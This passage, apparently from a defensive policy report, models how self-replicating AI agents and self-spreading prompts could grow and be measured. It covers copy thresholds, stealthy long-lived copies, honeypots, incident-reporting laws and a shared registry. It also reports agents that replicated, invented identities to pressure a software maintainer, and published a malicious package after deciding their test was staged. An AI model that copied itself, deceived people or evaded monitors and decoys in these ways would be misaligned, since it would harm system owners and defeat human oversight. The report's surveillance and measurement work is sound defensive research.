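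The result depends on strong assumptions: all the agents work on one shared attempt, a success adds agents in proportion to the size of the group, the fraction lost stays constant, and computing power and stolen credentials never run short. Crawley and Tanaka also tried less favourable versions of their example. If useful work grows more slowly than the group, the threshold rises from 463 to about 1,700. If a shared communication channel limits the work, the threshold is about 550, but when β is below 0.026 there is no threshold and every group declines. If crowding makes large groups less productive, only groups between about 760 and 2,600 agents grow.

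Nobody has measured β for replication. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents writing exploits for known software flaws, and got β values between 0.025 and 0.069. In the worked case, that range would put the threshold between about 90 and about 1,800 agents. Each fit uses only three points, and the test did not involve adding agents. Crawley and Tanaka say their model doesn't establish whether any current population is close to a threshold.

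Large groups of agents do exist. About 700 took part in the Hugging Face attack after finding a shared message board, and agents launched separately may be able to make contact without anyone intending it. Wu and colleagues tested two containers (isolated environments on one computer) created with a popular coding-agent tool's default settings, and one container could read three new messages from the other. Fifty introductions that look like independent failures could therefore become one group if the copies find each other.

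Agents that behave well on their own can also give false reassurance about self-spreading prompts. Wu and colleagues gave agents 20 tasks, first normally and then with unsafe, half-finished work already in their context. Across four model configurations, the agents took prohibited actions in 0–5% of the normal tasks and 40–95% of those with the unsafe work. A company that monitored only the normal tasks could easily have concluded that there was nothing to spread.

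To detect these effects, investigators would need to record how many copies were in contact and compare success per attempt across groups of different sizes. Crawley and Tanaka want developers to run the same comparison in controlled environments, gradually adding agents and repeating the measurements for each new model.

### A dangerous minority

The average R can be well below 1 even when some replicators have an R above 1. Suppose that 95% of introductions have an R of 0.4 and 5% have an R of 1.3, perhaps because a few people use a better harness, and that copies inherit their parent's R. The average R of the introductions is then 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 1.3, or about 0.45.

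With steady rates of copying and removal, an introduction of the dangerous type has a 1/1.3, or 77%, chance of dying out by luck. The chance that any given introduction takes off is then 5% × 23%, or 1.2%. The chance of takeoff is higher with even copying. *Emergence failure of early epidemics* (Breban and Schneider, 2024) gives the equation p = e^(−R(1 − p)) for the extinction probability p in that case. For an R of 1.3, p is 58%, so the chance of takeoff per introduction is 2.1%.

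At 1.2% per introduction, there is a 79% chance that none of the first 20 takes off and a 31% chance that none of the first 100 does. Until one does, the records look harmless, because dangerous chains that die out do so early and average only 4.3 copies, compared with 1.7 for the others. A hundred finished chains would contain about 177 copies on average, which gives an R of 0.44, so an analyst who assumed a single type would conclude that takeoff was impossible.

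Calculating R separately for each generation can reveal the mixture. The table shows the expected numbers from 100 introductions.

| Generation | Copies with R = 0.4 | Copies with R = 1.3 | Average R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (introductions) | 95 | 5 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 38 | 6.5 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 15 | 8.5 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 11 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 14 | 1.17 |

Neither type changes, but the average rises because the weaker type dies out. This differs from the uneven copying that k measures. A copy that lands by luck on a machine full of passwords may have many offspring, but they don't inherit its luck. If the offspring of prolific copies also tend to be prolific, they probably inherit the cause.

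With only a few introductions, the later generations may be empty, and an analyst would have to sort chains by model, harness and type of host instead. *Assessing the danger of self-sustained HIV epidemics in heterosexuals* estimated R from transmission chains and checked its trend separately for each subtype. The overall R peaked at 0.49 in 1996, and the long-term trend was downwards in every subtype, so the low average did not mask a subtype with a rising R. For replicators, sorting works only if the records contain the feature that separates the types. Even then, there is a 27% chance that all five dangerous introductions in the example would die out.

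### Lineages that improve

A replicator can also change as it spreads. *The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases* (Antia, Regoes and colleagues, 2003) studies pathogens that start with an R below 1 but may mutate into a variant with an R above 1. Each chain of the original pathogen eventually dies out unless it mutates. But every case is another chance for the variant to appear, and a higher R means more cases, so it raises the danger even if it stays below 1.

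Breban and Schneider give a simple approximation for the chance that one introduction leads to sustained spread:

m × (1 − p)/(1 − R)

A chain contains 1/(1 − R) cases on average, m is the chance that a case produces the variant, and 1 − p is the chance that the variant does not die out by chance. Suppose m is 1% and the variant has an R of 1.5, which gives it a one-in-three chance of surviving. The approximation is too high when R is close to 1, so these figures use the exact formula.

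| R of the original | Chance of sustained spread per introduction | Roughly one introduction in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.42% | 240 |
| 0.5 | 0.66% | 150 |
| 0.9 | 2.7% | 37 |

Raising the variant's R from 1.5 to 3 would only double these chances. The chances are lower if the pathogen needs several mutations, as *Pathogen evolution in the emergence of infectious disease outbreaks* shows with software that reproduces the 2003 calculations.

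Past failures provide little information about such rare events. If each introduction has a 0.7% chance of takeoff, a hundred introductions would all fail about half the time. Arinaminpathy and McLean conclude that no number of failures can rule out adaptation, and that cases after the first hundred add very little information. *Insights into the Evolution and Emergence of a Novel Infectious Disease* (Kubiak, Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2010) shows that the timing is also uncertain, because the number of introductions before takeoff has a standard deviation about as large as its mean. In the middle row of the table, there is a 28% chance of takeoff within 50 introductions and a 14% chance that 300 will pass without it.

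The live virus in the oral polio vaccine can change in this way. Its R is below 1 by design, but *A general framework for modelling the impact of co-infections on pathogen evolution* notes that the virus can evolve to spread more easily.

An AI replicator's notes can improve even if its weights never change. Volný reports that in Anthropic's experiments, a nine-billion-parameter model set itself up on new hardware 45% of the time, and 61–84% of the time when each generation passed its notes to the next. If nothing else changed, that improvement would raise an R of 0.6 to between 0.8 and 1.1. The experiments covered one stage of replication under test conditions, so they don't establish that a whole lineage would improve.

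The biological model may understate the risk for two reasons. First, mutations are random and rarely help, but every copy of an AI replicator can write notes about what went wrong, and these are more likely to help. Second, a pathogen's adaptations are lost when its chain of infections dies out, but a criminal whose replicator fails can correct the harness and launch it again, so the fiftieth introduction may be considerably better than the first.

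Improvement within a lineage makes R rise from one generation to the next, just as a mixture of types does. Investigators could distinguish the two by comparing the harness and memory files of late copies with those of the introduction. If the files are essentially the same, the lineage was probably dangerous from the start. Comparing successive introductions from the same source would show whether the person behind them was learning.

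### The copies that escape notice

Takedown times can be misleading because defenders mostly record the copies they catch, and those tend to be short-lived. Suppose 80 of 100 copies are noisy and defenders remove them after two days. The other 20 are well hidden and last 20 days, until their stolen credit runs out. The true average lifetime is 5.6 days. If each copy makes one successful copy every six days, R is 0.93.

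Now suppose investigators record all the noisy copies but only two of the hidden ones. The average lifetime in their records is (80 × 2 + 2 × 20)/82, or 2.4 days, which gives an R of 0.41. The survival methods described earlier don't correct this, because the other 18 hidden copies aren't in the records.

Long-lived copies matter even more if copying is slow. Volný reports that on cheap hardware a small model took 28 to 51 hours just to prepare a new copy to run, and a larger one 71 to 150 hours. At those speeds, a copy removed within a day has no time to reproduce, so nearly all the spread comes from copies that defenders take longer to find.

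A search of randomly chosen machines, including those that have raised no alarm, would expose the problem. In the example, about 71% of the copies running at any moment are hidden, compared with 2% of those in the records. But averaging the lifetimes of the copies found in the search would give almost 15 days and an R of 2.5, which are too high because long-lived copies are more likely to be running on the day of the search. An analyst can correct for this by weighting each copy by one divided by its lifetime. Defenders could also place harmless test copies on their own machines and time how long their staff take to find them.

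### Could spread slow itself down?

R may also fall as a replicator spreads, in which case small outbreaks would overstate later spread. Experts quoted by Live Science expect transfers of model weights to attract attention on monitored company networks. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic sees a trade-off between stealth and speed. A replicator that copies itself quickly sends large files to many devices, which helps defenders find it.

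Hardware could also limit what a large population can do. According to Volný, Anthropic estimates that a fleet about the size of Kimwolf could hold some 133,000 copies of a model, but that their combined computing power would be at most that of about 40 data-centre GPUs. If so, cooperation would help much less than Crawley and Tanaka's basic model assumes.

These limits would make some outbreaks smaller but wouldn't necessarily prevent them. Suppose R starts at 1.3 and a replicator can reach 10,000 suitable machines, each of which can host it only once. R falls to 1 after the replicator has used about 2,300 machines, and the outbreak ends after reaching roughly 4,200. Noisy transfers are also a weaker defence in homes, where nobody is likely to be monitoring the network.

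The strongest reason to expect R to fall is probably that defenders learn. A warning about one replicator could help defenders everywhere remove its copies faster. But defenders need examples to learn from, and if R jumps, earlier outbreaks may have been too small to provide enough of them. Arinaminpathy and McLean expect the first large outbreaks to be harder to contain after an abrupt change than after a gradual one, because after an abrupt change the fully adapted form causes nearly all of them. What defenders learn may also apply to only one replicator. If its R falls because they have learned to recognize its files, the new estimate will be too low for a replicator with a different harness.

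## Who could collect the records, and who must report now?

One company's findings about a replicator help others only if the companies share records, and a chain would probably cross several companies' machines. Suppose that ten cloud companies each host a tenth of all copies, each company finds every copy on its own machines, and R is 0.9. Nine in ten copies are then descendants, but only one in ten descendants runs at the same company as its parent. A company working alone would find parents for 9% of its copies and estimate R at 0.09. If the ten companies pooled their records, they would get 0.9.

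### What each collector could see

The table shows what evidence each possible collector would have of the three kinds of replicator.

| Collector | Replicators that carry their own model | Replicators that copy only their instructions | Self-spreading prompts | Reasons to stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Little, unless the weights left their own servers | Every request, with its account and API key | Text that reaches agents using their models | Bad publicity, lawsuits |
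| Companies that host open models | Downloads of weights | Requests, if the copy pays them to run a model | Text that reaches agents using models they run | Weak evidence, huge numbers of users |
| Cloud and server providers | Account, payment, GPU use, traffic | Account and payment | Very little | The copy may be a paying customer |
| Network operators | Large transfers | Connections to model companies | Almost nothing | Privacy rules |
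| Security firms | Files and programs on clients' machines | The same | Agents' memory files, if the firm checks them | Duties to clients |
| National cyber-response teams | Whatever victims and companies report | The same | The same | Secrecy, heavy workload |
| AI safety institutes | Copying in their own tests | The same | The same | Agreements with developers |
| Independent researchers | Public traces | Public posts and files | Public posts and files | Legal risk |

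If a replicator copies only its instructions, the developer of the model it calls could link parent and offspring even when they run on different clouds. The developer could no longer track the offspring if it switched to a competitor's model.

Developers haven't been eager to share such evidence. About a week after the report on DseWiki came out, ten more websites had been added to it, but OpenAI had acknowledged only the wiki, according to Axios. The company was promising a framework for disclosing similar events. IST compared that summer's disclosures by companies and the UK's AI Security Institute and found that their level of detail varied, which would make them hard to combine.

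Companies that host open models have download logs, but legitimate downloads would far outnumber any made by replicators. If a popular model had a million downloads a month and replicators made 100 of them, a detector that caught every replicator but wrongly flagged one in a thousand legitimate downloads would produce about 1,000 false leads alongside the 100 real ones. The logs also wouldn't record cases where a parent sends the weights directly to its offspring.

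A cloud company can see who rented a server, how they paid, how heavily the GPU is being used and whether the machine is contacting hundreds of servers owned by strangers. But it often can't examine the files without breaching its contract with the customer. Closing the account for abuse solves the company's problem, and telling outsiders brings it only extra work and bad publicity. The providers that ask customers the fewest questions are the most likely to have replicators as customers.

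Network operators would notice volume more easily than content, since most traffic is encrypted. At 100 megabits per second, a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 72 minutes to transfer. A household that downloads that much could be installing a large video game, but a smart TV uploading it would be very unusual. A self-spreading prompt is only a few kilobytes, so it would look like any other message.

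Security firms have software on many clients' machines, so they could recognize the same harness in two places. But their clients are better defended than most. IST notes that Hugging Face relied heavily on its own AI-based defences to detect the July attack, and that weaker organisations could easily have suffered more damage. Takedown times from security firms' records would therefore underestimate how long replicators last on household devices and neglected servers. These firms have a reason to report striking discoveries, which are good advertising, but that also gives them a reason to exaggerate.

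A national cyber-response team can ask several companies about the same case and contact its counterparts abroad, but it depends on someone reporting the case first.

AI safety institutes can record failed attempts in detail, but mainly in their own tests. The UK institute's August report, which IST considers the most thorough of the summer's disclosures, lists 17 unsanctioned actions, 15 by a Claude Mythos 5 agent and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer refused to approve the code, so a record of completed attacks would have left the case out.

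Independent researchers look in places officials might never think of. One of the sites volunteers found was a wiki for a high school chemistry class, according to Axios. But the volunteers have no account records and can't lawfully log in to a stranger's server to check what is running there. Outside evaluators who work with developers also risk losing that work if they report a problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California's law doesn't protect evaluation companies from retaliation.

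### What the law requires

Three American states and the European Union have laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents. The state laws are California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The EU's AI Act sets a general duty to report, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives the details for general-purpose AI models.

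One case can show how each would apply. Somebody finds a copy of an open model with 27 billion parameters on a rented server. Nobody accepts responsibility for it, and it has harmed no one.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of frontier models | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers of frontier models | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
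| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
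| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| Must anyone report the test case? | No | No | No | Almost certainly not |

All three states also require developers to notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives 1 January 2027 as the Illinois act's effective date. The act's 2028 date applies to safety frameworks and audits, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) can be read as postponing incident reports until then too.

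#### Why the state laws miss the test case

The states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 600 trillion tokens to qualify, many times what developers have reported using. The California Legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

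A larger model wouldn't change the answer. The states recognize four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
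- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Unlike the first three, the fourth doesn't require harm, but the developer of an open model has no controls or monitoring on a copy somebody else downloaded. These laws apply only to developers, so the cloud company has no duty under them, whatever it finds.

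California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents with smaller models voluntarily. All three states also let members of the public report critical safety incidents, so a cloud company or volunteer could report one. But officials have to review only developers' reports, and a harmless copy wouldn't meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

#### The European wording

The EU code comes closer, because it calls for providers to report the theft or escape of a model's weights within five days, even if nobody is hurt. But the European Commission's definition covers only weights accessed or transferred from "secure storage". Anyone can download an open model's weights, so copying them doesn't qualify. If the copy had broken into the server instead of renting it, the model's provider might have had to report a serious cyberattack, but only if the code covered the model and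 the provider learned of the break-in.

If the copy on the same server were a closed frontier model that had escaped from its developer, the code would require a report within five days. The three states would require a report of an escape that injured nobody only if it met their conditions on deception. A model that hid its escape from the developer might well meet them.

The code itself is optional. Developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

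#### What the reports would contain

A report under SB 53 needs only a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The EU code calls for start and end dates, the chain of events, the model involved, and a root-cause analysis. Later reports should also cover any related patterns, including data on near misses. Companies must keep their documentation for at least five years.

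The code lets a company add similar incidents that occur within the reporting period to its report on the first one. This saves paperwork but would complicate surveillance, because one report could cover ten copies without recording which copy made which.

An outbreak could also grow substantially before a report is due. At an R of 1.2 and a generation time of two days, the expected number of replicators grows by about 30% in 72 hours, by nearly 60% in five days and almost fourfold in 15 days. These deadlines start running only when the developer learns of the incident, and Anthropic took at least six months to find its fourth breach.

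Outsiders would wait much longer, because reports to all three states are exempt from public-records requests. CalMatters (2025) notes that companies' trade secrets may be removed even from the versions that California's governor and legislators receive. Annual summaries of anonymized, aggregated information start in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Listing the size of each chain in a summary would be enough to estimate R, but none of the laws requires it.

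The fines in SB 53, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under the act if they fail to report.

All three state laws would let developers comply with an equivalent federal rule instead, although Illinois will accept only one that also requires independent audits. IST reports that after the Hugging Face attack, advocacy groups asked the White House and Congress for a federal investigation, a House subcommittee requested a briefing from OpenAI, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. These requests concern past incidents and wouldn't require a cloud company to report copies it finds in the future.

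### Sensors and decoys

Most of these collectors would start looking only after something seemed wrong. But people who set up sensors and decoys know in advance how much they are watching, so they can tell whether they are detecting more because activity has risen or because they are searching more thoroughly.

Researchers measured earlier computer worms by monitoring unused internet addresses. Nobody has a good reason to contact such an address, so a worm that picks its targets at random stands out. In *Code-Red* (2002), Moore, Shannon and Brown used this method to count more than 359,000 machines that the Code Red worm infected in less than 14 hours. Their largest block contained one in every 256 internet addresses, so a worm choosing at random would hit it about once in 256 tries.

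*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to Mirai, a program that took over cameras, routers and other household devices by guessing factory passwords. The researchers watched 4.7 million unused addresses for seven months. They could identify Mirai's probes almost perfectly because it filled one field of each probe with the target's own address, where ordinary software puts a more or less random number. Mirai infected about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, initially doubling every 75 minutes, and later peaked at around 600,000.

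The researchers also set up decoys that looked like vulnerable devices. The decoys collected copies of the program, which helped the researchers track its variants as they changed.

Even with such good data, infected devices were hard to count. Mirai's probes came from more than 55 million addresses over the seven months, because household devices often change address. The peak of 600,000 is an estimate of how many devices were infected at the same time. An AI replicator on smart TVs would be hard to count for the same reason, and an investigator who treated each address as a new copy would greatly overstate the outbreak.

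#### What would carry over

Unused addresses would be much less useful for detecting a slow replicator. The 4.7 million addresses in the Mirai study make up about one in 900 IPv4 addresses. A device that sends ten random probes a second would hit one about every 90 seconds on average. An AI agent that attacks one random address every 50 minutes, the pace in Palisade's tests, would take about a month to hit one, and defenders may well have removed it by then.

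An agent also has little reason to pick targets at random. It can look up servers that run a particular program, or try machines listed in files on the one it has just captured, without ever contacting unused addresses. Its activity may also have no consistent pattern to search for, since agents can write new commands for each target. The method might still work for replicators on household devices, if they search for one another the way Mirai did.

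Decoys are more promising because they can attract an agent that chooses its targets carefully. A decoy server could appear to have a powerful GPU and an unpatched vulnerability. For replicators that copy only their instructions, defenders could leave fake API keys where an intruder would look, and the model company could flag any attempt to use them. To catch self-spreading prompts, researchers could run AI assistants with no real users, let them read shared files, and check what ends up in their memories.

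Reworr and Volkov (2024) tried something similar in *LLM Agent Honeypot*. They put decoy servers on the internet and hid instructions in the text the servers returned, which a language model might follow but a simple attack script would ignore. They also measured response times, since a language model usually replies faster than a person could. In about three months, they recorded some eight million attacks and eight possible AI agents. At a rate of one in a million, investigators would need automatic filtering. The rate is probably higher now that agents are more capable, but we can't tell how much higher from the old figure.

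#### What decoys could measure

Suppose 100,000 servers look suitable to a replicator, 200 of them are decoys, and each copy attacks 40 at random. A single copy has about an 8% chance of hitting at least one decoy, while a chain of ten copies has a 55% chance. With 400 decoys, the chain's chance rises to 80%.

Large chains are still more likely to be found, but with decoys an analyst can correct for this because the chances of discovery are known. If investigators trace the whole chain after each hit, an isolated copy with an 8% chance of discovery should count as about 13 chains, and a chain of ten copies as about 1.8. This correction assumes that replicators attack at random, so the weights are wrong if they prefer or avoid decoys.

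The rate of hits also shows growth. If hits double every two weeks while the number of decoys stays the same, and copies last five days on average, then with steady rates of copying and removal

R = 1 + (5 × ln 2)/14 = 1.25

This works for an outbreak that is already growing. Below the threshold for self-sustaining spread, investigators would still have to trace each copy's origin. A decoy helps with that too, because its log contains the attacker's address and any files the attacker transferred.

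Operators must prevent a captured replicator from attacking anyone else. An agent may notice those restrictions and become suspicious, but that wouldn't necessarily stop it. IST reports that before Claude published its malicious Python package, it reasoned that doing so on the real internet would be an actual attack, then decided that the environment was staged and carried on. But criminals could tell their agents to leave anything that looks like a decoy, so the copies that got caught would be the less careful ones.

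### The smallest workable registry

Companies could begin with a common record for each copy, containing the fields described earlier. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* refers to an existing EU template for serious incidents with systemic-risk models. Regulators could add any of these fields that the template lacks.

One body should then remove duplicate reports and link the copies into chains. If a cloud company, a university and a security firm all report the same copy, only somebody with all three reports can merge them. A national cyber-response team, with help from an AI safety institute, seems the best host because it already handles confidential reports about attacks. The body that runs the registry should not be able to fine the companies that report to it. In Illinois, the Attorney General receives incident reports and can seek penalties, which could make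 a company's lawyers cautious about volunteering information.

Companies could compare evidence without revealing all of it. Each would combine a sensitive identifier, such as a cryptocurrency wallet or an attacker's internet address, with a shared secret key, and send the registry only a hash of the result. If two companies submitted the same hash, the registry would put them in touch. Without the key, anyone who saw a hashed address could identify it by hashing all of the roughly four billion IPv4 addresses and checking for a match. The registry's staff could do the same if they had the key, so they shouldn't have it.

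Companies and outside researchers also need legal protection so they can submit reports in good faith without risking retaliation or a lawsuit over the disclosure. That protection shouldn't excuse a company from liability for letting the replicator escape.

New York may be a starting point, because its act authorizes the new office to consider additional reporting requirements, including information gathered after an incident and plans for sharing it. The office could probably ask frontier developers for better records. Extending the reporting duty to cloud companies would almost certainly require a new law, so they would have to participate voluntarily at first.

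#### Reports of zero

Every participant should report regularly, even when it has found nothing, and state how much it searched. If a company checks 3,000 randomly chosen GPU servers with a method that would detect any copy, and finds none, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 of its servers has a copy. A company with a million servers could still have copies on nearly 1,000 of them. If the method would detect only half of the copies, that limit doubles to about 2,000.

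#### Cost, privacy and secrecy

The registry itself would be cheap at first. If it received 200 records a year and each took two working days to check and link, two full-time investigators could handle the work. Costs would rise steeply in a large outbreak, and the registry would then have to record a sample of copies in full and only count the rest.

Decoys cost more, and how much more depends on how realistic they are. If a data-centre GPU rents for $2 an hour, 200 decoys with one real GPU each would cost about $3.5 million a year. Ordinary servers made to look as if they had GPUs might cost $10 a month each, or $24,000 a year for 200. A model of useful size wouldn't run properly on those, so they would measure attacks but not working copies. A sensible mixture would be many cheap decoys and a handful with real GPUs.

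Privacy is a more serious objection. A replicator's memory files may contain passwords and personal data it has stolen, and a developer's logs contain ordinary users' conversations. The registry needs only the dates, counts and links, so companies can keep the files themselves. Checking randomly chosen servers is harder to justify, because most of the customers have done nothing suspicious. A cloud company could first check GPU use and outgoing attacks, which it can see from outside the server, and open files only if both seemed wrong or the customer had agreed. But it would then miss quiet copies on the servers of customers who refused.

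Self-spreading prompts raise the most serious privacy problem, because finding them means searching people's messages and files. The company that runs the messaging service could search automatically for known malicious text and report only totals, but this would miss prompts that an agent had reworded.

Developers will also want to protect commercial secrets, and some of what they know would help attackers. Most of the calculations in the earlier sections don't require those details. The registry could publish the number of introductions and copies each quarter, the size of every chain, the takedown times and the number of machines searched, without naming a company or describing a weakness. As long as incidents are rare, readers might guess which company was involved, so the registry should publish only worldwide totals at first.

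The participants would need to see more, including how much each of the others had searched. A company that searches hard and reports five copies looks worse than a competitor that reports none. If the competitor must also report that it checked no machines, the comparison is fairer and companies gain less by not looking.
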